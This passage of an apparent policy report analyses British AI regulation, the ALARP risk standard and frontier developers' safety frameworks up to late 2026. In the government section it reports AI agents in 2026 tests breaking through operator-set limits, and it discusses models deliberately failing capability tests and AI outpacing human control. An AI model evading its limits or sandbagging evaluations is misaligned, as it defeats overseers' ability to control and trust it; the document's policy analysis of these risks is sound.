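According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the British government has preferred since 2022 to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators rather than regulate the technology itself. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the Conservative government said that the few companies that build the most capable models might need targeted binding requirements. It reasoned that people can use a general-purpose model in any sector, so no existing regulator is clearly responsible for it. The government said it would legislate only if existing powers and voluntary measures proved inadequate, and if it was confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation.

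Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election was more definite, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, urges the government to keep that pledge. By September 2024 the new government was drafting a bill. Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) said the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into an arm's-length body.

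The Blair Institute suggested early 2025 as the ideal time to introduce the bill, but the government did not open a consultation on schedule. Evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights mentions rumours of a delay "into the new year" and adds that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

### What HSE requires of employers

The clearest official British statement on ALARP and AI comes from HSE, which enforces the duty at work. HSE says that employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce those risks, including cyber threats, "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's remit also covers AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in a summary that the existing law sets goals, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses. HSE hopes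 that benchmarks will develop until AI is no longer a novel risk and employers manage it like any other.

HSE therefore applies the British duty in full, but mainly to the organisations that use AI. Suppose a chemical plant uses a frontier model to schedule maintenance. The operator has to consider what would happen if the model postponed the inspection of a corroding valve, and it might have to pay an engineer to approve every change. However, the operator cannot retrain the model and may know little about how the developer tested it.

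HSE defines a duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, which might seem to include AI developers. Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects the public from risks arising from an employer's business, and AI developers are employers. Read literally, the section could apply to a London laboratory whose model helped someone make a pathogen. Section 6 also imposes duties on those who design or supply articles for use at work.

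Both arguments have weaknesses. Parliament wrote section 6 with machinery and equipment in mind, and a model on a distant server may not count as an "article". The Act applies mainly to work in Great Britain, while the largest developers do most of their work in America and China. It also covers only risks to health and safety, so a cyberattack that caused £1 billion of damage without endangering anyone would fall outside it. HSE's statement about workplace uses does not resolve these questions.

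Ritchie gives a practical reason for putting duties on developers as well. If the law requires models to resist users' attempts to get round their safeguards, a regulator can ask the few frontier companies to do this once, rather than asking thousands of businesses that lack the expertise and access to do it. He compares this with road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

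### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare regulating developers through broad principles and through specific rules. A principle might require that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty about what to do and are easier and cheaper to enforce. But they encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date, while principles adapt better to new technology.

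Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor developers' compliance while the government urgently built up expertise. More requirements would probably become rules over time. HSE's system works similarly, with codes and guidance filling in a broad duty as good practice develops.

Schuett and colleagues' recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. If these assumptions are wrong, more rules may be better from the start. The British nuclear industry's complaints about ALARP give some reason to doubt that developers can cope with the uncertainty. AI developers may be rich enough to bear it, but they would have far fewer precedents to guide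 them than the nuclear industry has.

Like the European Commission's phrase "as far as possible", "safe and secure" also does not specify when a developer may stop reducing risk. ALARP would fill that gap. The sample principle has no test of cost, so whether a developer could use cost as a reason to stop would depend on legislators' final wording.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, which Markus Anderljung also co-wrote, recommends a "flexible, principles-based regulator" to oversee the most advanced AI development in Britain. The regulator would judge compliance, and a principles-based approach would allow it to apply ALARP, an ordinary cost-benefit test or a fixed limit on risk.

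The same work acknowledges that Britain has limited leverage, because it has neither America's influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. A developer that found a British duty too expensive could withhold its model from Britain and lose much less business than by withholding it from the EU.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, in November 2023. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, and would cover any business that develops, deploys or uses AI.

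The bill uses the phrase "so far as reasonably practicable" twice, both times about bias rather than catastrophes. One principle is that AI should not, so far as reasonably practicable, perpetuate unlawful discrimination in its input data. Each business would also need an AI officer to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that its data were unbiased. A bank whose past loan decisions had disadvantaged women would have to correct for this before training a model on those decisions, unless that would take unreasonable effort.

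The AI officer would also have an unqualified duty to ensure the "safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use of AI". Read literally, the bill would let a company cite cost to excuse biased data but not unsafe use. Holmes probably did not intend an absolute duty of safety, because another clause requires the Authority to consider whether burdens on business are proportionate, including whether a measure's cost is proportionate to the risk and whether the measure makes Britain more competitive. This is weaker than ALARP's test of gross disproportion, and HSE does not let a firm count national competitiveness against a safeguard.

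Under the bill, ministers would write the detailed duties in regulations and could create offences and fines. Businesses would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their systems. The bill does not specify what would follow from a bad audit, or who would have to prove that a measure was not reasonably practicable.

Holmes brought the bill back in the 2024–26 session of Parliament. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), he still called for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill". Holmes secured a Lords debate in June 2026, in which the former minister Lord Harper supported common principles but opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties to promote growth and innovation.

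Those regulators may not be able to do much more without help. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI but none is dedicated to it. They told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough.

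### A narrow bill, or a new regulator

The Blair Institute's paper recommends a much narrower bill, aimed at well-resourced developers of highly capable models. The bill would impose binding duties to manage and report risks, but leave the technical details to regulators and expert bodies. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

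The paper calls the Seoul commitments a good starting point but advises against copying them straight into an Act of Parliament, because some would be hard to turn into legal requirements. It recommends "effective and proportionate requirements" instead. A developer could presumably argue that a disproportionate measure was unlawful, but the paper does not set a test of gross disproportion or discuss ALARP.

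Under this plan, AISI would monitor developers' compliance and report on it publicly, but would not enforce the law. The Institute fears that companies would trust AISI less if it became a regulator. At first, existing regulators would enforce the duties, or ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. A new regulator might follow. This arrangement may protect companies' trust in AISI less than intended, because a company has little reason to be more open with an institute whose findings can lead to a fine than with one that issues the fine itself.

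Ritchie takes this problem more seriously. He proposes a new regulator for the largest models, separate from AISI and with strict limits on what the two may share. He argues that AISI cannot compel a company to cooperate or to fix a danger it finds, and that companies may become less willing to volunteer their models as the models grow more dangerous. The drawback of his solution is duplication, since the regulator would need its own staff and its own access to the models if AISI did not share its findings.

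The new regulator would enforce the Seoul commitments and require testing before release. Ritchie does not discuss whether cost could excuse a developer from complying, and the Seoul text has no exception for it. If the regulator only enforced the commitments, it would have to accept thresholds written by the companies. Ritchie wants models to meet minimum safety standards, which suggests the regulator could reject a weak threshold, but he does not say how it would decide whether a threshold is too weak.

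The two proposals were also written at different times. The Blair Institute wrote in 2024 that frontier models posed only limited cyber and biological risks, so a restrictive approach was not yet justified. Ritchie agrees that the case for regulation then relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities. He thinks this changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and the company decided who could use it.

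Another objection applies to any British law. The Blair Institute points out that developers do most of their work elsewhere, so a measure that only slows or restricts a model's release in Britain does little for safety. ALARP would also require less of a developer if it covered only British users. Suppose a filter would prevent £10 million of expected harm a year if the developer applied it worldwide. If British users accounted for 5 per cent of that harm, a filter for them alone would prevent £500,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the most the developer would have to spend falls from £30 million to £1.5 million. A duty to protect people in Britain from the developer's users everywhere would have more effect, but it could be hard to enforce against a foreign company.

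Some people go further and argue that Britain should accept the best foreign models with as few restrictions as possible. They say that if a model abroad helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain anyway, and a country with access to the model could use it to look for a cure. Ritchie replies that this works only where defence is easier than attack, and that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. He adds that a national rule can deal with harms that cross borders less easily, such as a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children.

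### A ban on superintelligence

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from the campaign group ControlAI would ban artificial superintelligence outright. It defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked to develop one in Britain would commit a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

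The bill has no band of tolerable risk for superintelligence, whereas HSE's framework allows exceptions even in its top band. A developer charged with intentionally developing it could not defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary code.

The recklessness offence leaves more room for argument. A court would ask whether there was a substantial risk and whether a reasonable person with the same "knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have gone ahead. This test resembles negligence more than ALARP. The reference to resources could help a poor company, whereas HSE ignores a firm's ability to pay.

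The bill also regulates four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvements in these skills. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk that its work would produce such an improvement. Unlike the ban, these rules therefore weigh burden against risk, but mainly to limit what the Home Secretary may prescribe. A developer that ignored a precaution would need a "reasonable excuse", which the bill does not define.

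This proportionality has limited effect because other clauses are much stricter. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill would count as facilitating superintelligence and be a crime whatever its purpose. A company that trained an AI system to break into networks so their owners could repair them might commit the most serious offence in the bill. Automated AI research would also be illegal. But the offences would not cover work done wholly outside Britain, so an American developer could continue such work in the United States.

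| Proposal | Who would judge compliance? | Could a developer plead cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Regulators, with help from third parties | It would depend on how the principle was worded |
| *From Turing to Tomorrow* | A new regulator | It would depend on the standard chosen |
| Holmes | Existing regulators, an AI Authority and accredited auditors | Yes for biased data; not expressly for unsafe use |
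| Blair Institute | Existing regulators or ministers, using AISI's evidence | Requirements would have to be proportionate |
| Ritchie | A new regulator, separate from AISI | Not addressed; the Seoul text has no exception for cost |
| ControlAI | The Home Secretary, inspectors and the courts | Not against the ban; precautions must be proportionate to risk |

### The government's position in late 2026

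In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI broke through limits that their operators had set. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reported these incidents to Parliament on 7 September in his statement *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He announced money for biosecurity and incident response, and pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require health, energy and transport services to manage cyber threats. The Bill's duties, like those HSE enforces on users of AI, would fall on organisations that a dangerous model might affect. He did not propose a law for the model's developer.

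Narayan said existing best practice on security, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If he is right, ALARP would have been easier to apply to them than to a possible biological attack, because good practice already existed. The developers might have replied that the practice was too new, since the National Cyber Security Centre published its advice on deploying AI agents only in August.

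A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry had asked what regulation might be needed to protect human rights when people develop and use AI, and had taken evidence from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan. Protecting human rights is a much wider purpose than preventing catastrophes, and the committee's proposal was closer to Holmes's bill than to the narrow one Labour had promised.

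More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Narayan then argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is probably not committing a crime. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety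 duty, because a developer that paid for all its data could lawfully train a dangerous model.

Narayan sounded more open to legislation on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and used the factory inspectorate of 1833 as his example. He said earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, compared with the four original inspectors. But those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI depends on companies for access to their models.

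On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI believed AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though it was not certain. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. These aims do not specify how much risk is acceptable or whether cost can justify omitting a safeguard.

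Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in testing their models. Some developers were already asking for more. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published principles for AI legislation that month, which included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators.

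AISI was also due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Such standards could eventually provide the recognised good practice that frontier AI lacks. HSE can hold employers to good practice because the 1974 Act places a duty on them that HSE can enforce. Without a similar duty on developers, AISI could only ask them to follow its standards.

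## 2023–2026: what developers' own frameworks accept and refuse

Where no law sets a level of safety, developers use their own frameworks to decide whether to go ahead with a frontier model. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The other signatories at the Seoul summit promised to publish similar frameworks. Companies can rewrite these documents, and Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026.

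Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains neither "ALARP" nor "reasonably practicable". Under the policy's own standard, the company explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have mostly relied on capability thresholds, and xAI on test scores.

### Where the companies draw the line

The Future of Life Institute compared five frameworks from 2025 with the EU Code's rules on acceptable risk. It found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

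| Company and version | Where the line lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Specified abilities to help with weapons of mass destruction or to automate AI research | Stronger safeguards, some of which the company had yet to define |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability worsens existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" capability opens new ones | Safeguards at High; a halt to development at Critical |
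| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse and for automated AI research | A plan for safeguards, or no deployment until the company has dealt with the risk |
| Meta, July 2025 | The model gives significant help with a catastrophic attack, or could "uniquely enable" one | No release in the first case; an end to development in the second |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, or is dishonest at least half the time on a published test | No specific safeguards tied to these limits |

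The Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose one for weapons. It listed the specific abilities that worried it, but shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the British AI Safety Institute. The secrecy is reasonable, since the list could guide an attacker, but it prevents most outsiders from telling whether a model has crossed the threshold.

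xAI's limits are the easiest to check, at least for anyone who has the test questions, but they measure behaviour and not risk. Suppose a model answers just under 5 per cent of restricted questions, and so passes. If a user rephrased a question 20 times, and each attempt had a separate 5 per cent chance of success, the user would get an answer about 64 per cent of the time. (Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the user learns from each refusal.) The limit also treats a question about laboratory hygiene and a question about making a virus more contagious as equal, if both are on the restricted list.

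As the Institute describes these frameworks, the extra safeguards apply only once a model reaches a threshold. South, the imaginary developer that left out a £12,000 filter, could keep leaving it out while its model stayed below the relevant threshold.

### Sixty-five criteria

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI measured such gaps more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons, and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

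| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row includes the decision about how much risk to accept. Even a company that copied the best of its peers would score only 39 per cent on that row, compared with 75 per cent on governance. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

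All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, in numbers or otherwise. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine an implied tolerance and may not notice when it loosens. The researchers found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

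Many frameworks also left the hardest decisions open. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not identify who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned a comparable role without explaining it.

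These scores measure what companies write down, and their practice may be better or worse. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the scoring takes judgement and rewards the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. Their benchmark was SaferAI's own method, which starts from a stated risk tolerance. A company that applied ALARP's weighing test without an upper limit on risk would probably score badly on tolerance, even though it would have to adopt safeguards that its rivals could skip.

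### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer would not consider it enough to fill these gaps. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding. Their essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, covers frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. It appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presents its contributors' views as their own.

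Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies treat a test result as settling what a model can do. When a model fails a dangerous task, the testers may not have found the right method, or the model may have failed on purpose. Collman and colleagues mark the problem by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences, so that safeguards apply to models "{assessed as}" reaching a threshold.

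A calculation shows why the missing words matter. Suppose that, before any testing, a developer puts the chance that its model has a certain dangerous ability at 10 per cent. Suppose also that its tests never raise a false alarm.

| If the model has the ability, the tests find it | Chance that it has the ability after the tests find nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.6% |
| 80% of the time | 2.2% |
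| 50% of the time | 5.3% |

A rule that lets the developer proceed whenever the tests find nothing treats all three rows alike. To decide whether 2.2 per cent is acceptable, the developer would also have to estimate how likely the ability is to cause a catastrophe.

Collman and colleagues also object that a list of foreseeable dangers leaves out those nobody has foreseen. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where developers have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow allow for those they still cannot detect. Most frameworks attempt the first task and some the second, but hardly any deal with the third. In its March 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. It also left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them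 well enough.

Their remedy is for companies to publish estimates of the total risk, including from unknown dangers, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. They answer the objection that critics would call the numbers wrong by saying that this is largely the purpose of publishing them. NASA and other organisations that face hard technical problems publish such estimates, which others can then correct.

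The criticism of testing is the strongest part of the essay. The EU Code requires companies to add a safety margin for much the same reason, since tests can understate a model's abilities. The remedy is less convincing. Estimates of AI risk can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so a company could publish a low figure that nobody could refute. The proposed stopping rule is also weaker than British practice. If a company only has to show that total benefits exceed total risk, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. A developer that sincerely expected its model to cure most diseases could accept a substantial chance of catastrophe. HSE's limit of tolerability is meant to rule out that kind of argument.

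### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

A year after the version that Collman and colleagues criticised, Anthropic moved towards weighing risks against benefits and dropped a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. However, the 2025 version said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world.

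Version 3.0 dropped the pledge itself on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

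The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. One threshold concerns a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. To keep this risk reliably low, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed, which would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's levels. Anthropic does not promise to do this itself. It promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, and policy advice for governments on detecting and responding to such threats.

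Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether and why the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". This is a cost-benefit test without gross disproportion, and the policy does not name a level of risk that benefits can never justify. The test applies to the model as a whole, not to each further safeguard.

Suppose a model brings the world £10 billion of benefits a year and £1 billion of expected harm, and a £50 million safeguard would halve the harm. The benefits exceed the harm with or without the safeguard, so the model passes the test in Anthropic's Risk Report either way. Even an ordinary cost-benefit test, applied to the safeguard alone, would require it, because it would prevent ten times as much harm as it cost. Anthropic might well adopt the safeguard, but the Risk Report's test does not oblige it to.

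Anthropic's reason for the change depends on a comparison that is hard to make. Pausing leaves the world less safe only if staying at the frontier lets a developer reduce the risk from others by more than its own models add. For example, if its models add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, its research and influence must lower the risk from everyone else by more than half a point. Collman and colleagues had already criticized Anthropic for publishing no analysis showing that its work reduced risk on balance.

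The revised policy partly addresses them. When the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that its own contribution is small, it must use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes that the reports "quantify risk". But the policy does not require Anthropic to quantify the benefit of staying at the frontier, on which the whole argument depends.

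The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the argument about competitors plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's oversight bodies, must also approve the report. This check is useful because the argument about competitors is the one most open to abuse.

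Outsiders have less power. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release, and they may finish after the board has seen the report. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. At least 200 employees see each report in full, so they are better placed than outsiders to spot a weak argument.

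### When a competitor is less careful

An appendix to the policy replaces the old pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. The two strongest apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

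| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
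| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and three other companies are about to develop highly capable models at the same time. Anthropic and two of the others can show that their models are safe, but the fourth company has hardly tried. The first commitment to delay does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

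In a safety case, a developer that lacks evidence may not proceed, whereas here Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It concedes that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. It promises to use its best judgement, but a lack of evidence does not itself require a delay.

The third commitment looks like HSE's rule on good practice and is the only one of the three that mentions cost. It would lapse if a safeguard cost Anthropic twice as much as it cost the competitor, whereas under ALARP the competitor's cost would make no difference.

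OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. That condition is tighter than anything in Anthropic's appendix, but its effect depends heavily on the baseline used to measure risk. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a certain attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. OpenAI could relax nothing if the baseline is 1 per cent, because the risk has already increased. With a baseline of 3 per cent, it could drop any safeguard that attackers would now avoid by using the rival's model.

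The second reading makes more sense of the clause, but it depends on the rival's model staying unprotected. If the rival fixed its model a month later, attackers would turn to OpenAI's. The clause would then reduce safety unless OpenAI restored the safeguard at once, which it could not do for any model whose weights it had released.

Meta's framework can produce a similar result without a separate clause, because it requires Meta to stop development only when a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a literal reading, Meta could continue developing the model once a competitor's model could enable the same attack. Meta's model might still give enough help to fall under the rule against release.

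The SaferAI researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Companies' promises cannot prevent this, because each promise depends on what other companies do.

OpenAI also says little about how good its safeguards must be. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version has "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently" could mean being 99 per cent sure that a filter works, or only 60 per cent sure.

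Even with laws in California and the EU, the companies keep these policies separate from their legal documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic likewise uses other documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. If a company breaks a promise that is in its voluntary policy but not in the framework it publishes under SB 53, it may face no penalty under that law unless it has also made a misleading statement about the promise.

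### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic soon faced the kind of decision its old pledge had covered. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delay a proactive step, not a response to an incident.

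Anthropic had concluded that training the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and security than it had at the time, according to Sky TG24's *Anthropic, ecco le cinque regole per un'IA più sicura secondo Amodei* (2026). Amodei added that six weeks was a very long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

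The details come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his essay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was reviewing its training data. If these improvements were still insufficient in January, it would delay the training again.

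This is closer to the old pledge than to a comparison of costs and benefits. Anthropic identified a standard, found that it fell short, and waited, although waiting was expensive and its competitors had not agreed to do the same. The 2026 policy permits this because it lets the company pause whenever it thinks fit. The decision also slightly weakens the case for the February revision, since it shows that a leading developer can stop for a while without its rivals. But a six-week pause is much easier to bear than the open-ended one the old policy could have required.

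The cost may also have been lower than Amodei's remark suggests. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, at a time of mounting criticism from the AI safety community. One day's trading is poor evidence, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

Outsiders could see whether Anthropic released a new model, but would find it much harder to check whether the company had met its own standard. Neither Sky TG24 nor Mynavi News gives a measure of "sufficient" alignment or security that would settle this in January. If training began on schedule, outsiders could not tell from these accounts whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company had become less willing to wait.

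Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work once the company has judged it safe for internal use. The aim is to give human researchers time to study each model before it helps build its successor. Because the period is fixed, an outsider with access to the company's records could check this rule more easily than a promise to be careful.

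### The law that Amodei asks for

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them "very small". ALARP starts from the same premise and adds a rule for deciding when a risk is small enough. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation would leave that decision to the authorities.

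Mynavi News lists the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess risk when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or accredited third parties would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
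- Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop those that did not.

The second and fifth items would take the final decision away from the company, which none of the frameworks does. They would also create something like HSE's top band, with a public authority deciding where it begins. Amodei would also keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed the rules but failed to take the necessary care would still have to pay for the damage. That is the reasonable care standard of American negligence law. Nothing in the list would oblige a company to keep looking for cheap safeguards against risks that were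 neither unacceptable nor in breach of a standard.

The waiting period Amodei wants in law is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is testing on itself. This is consistent with his company's argument about competitors, because a rule that binds every American developer disadvantages each of them less than a promise made alone. But such a rule would not bind developers in other countries, and Anthropic could still cite their behaviour as a reason to resist a stricter one.

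Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have joined the calls for legislation, but that the White House may be unreceptive to any bill.
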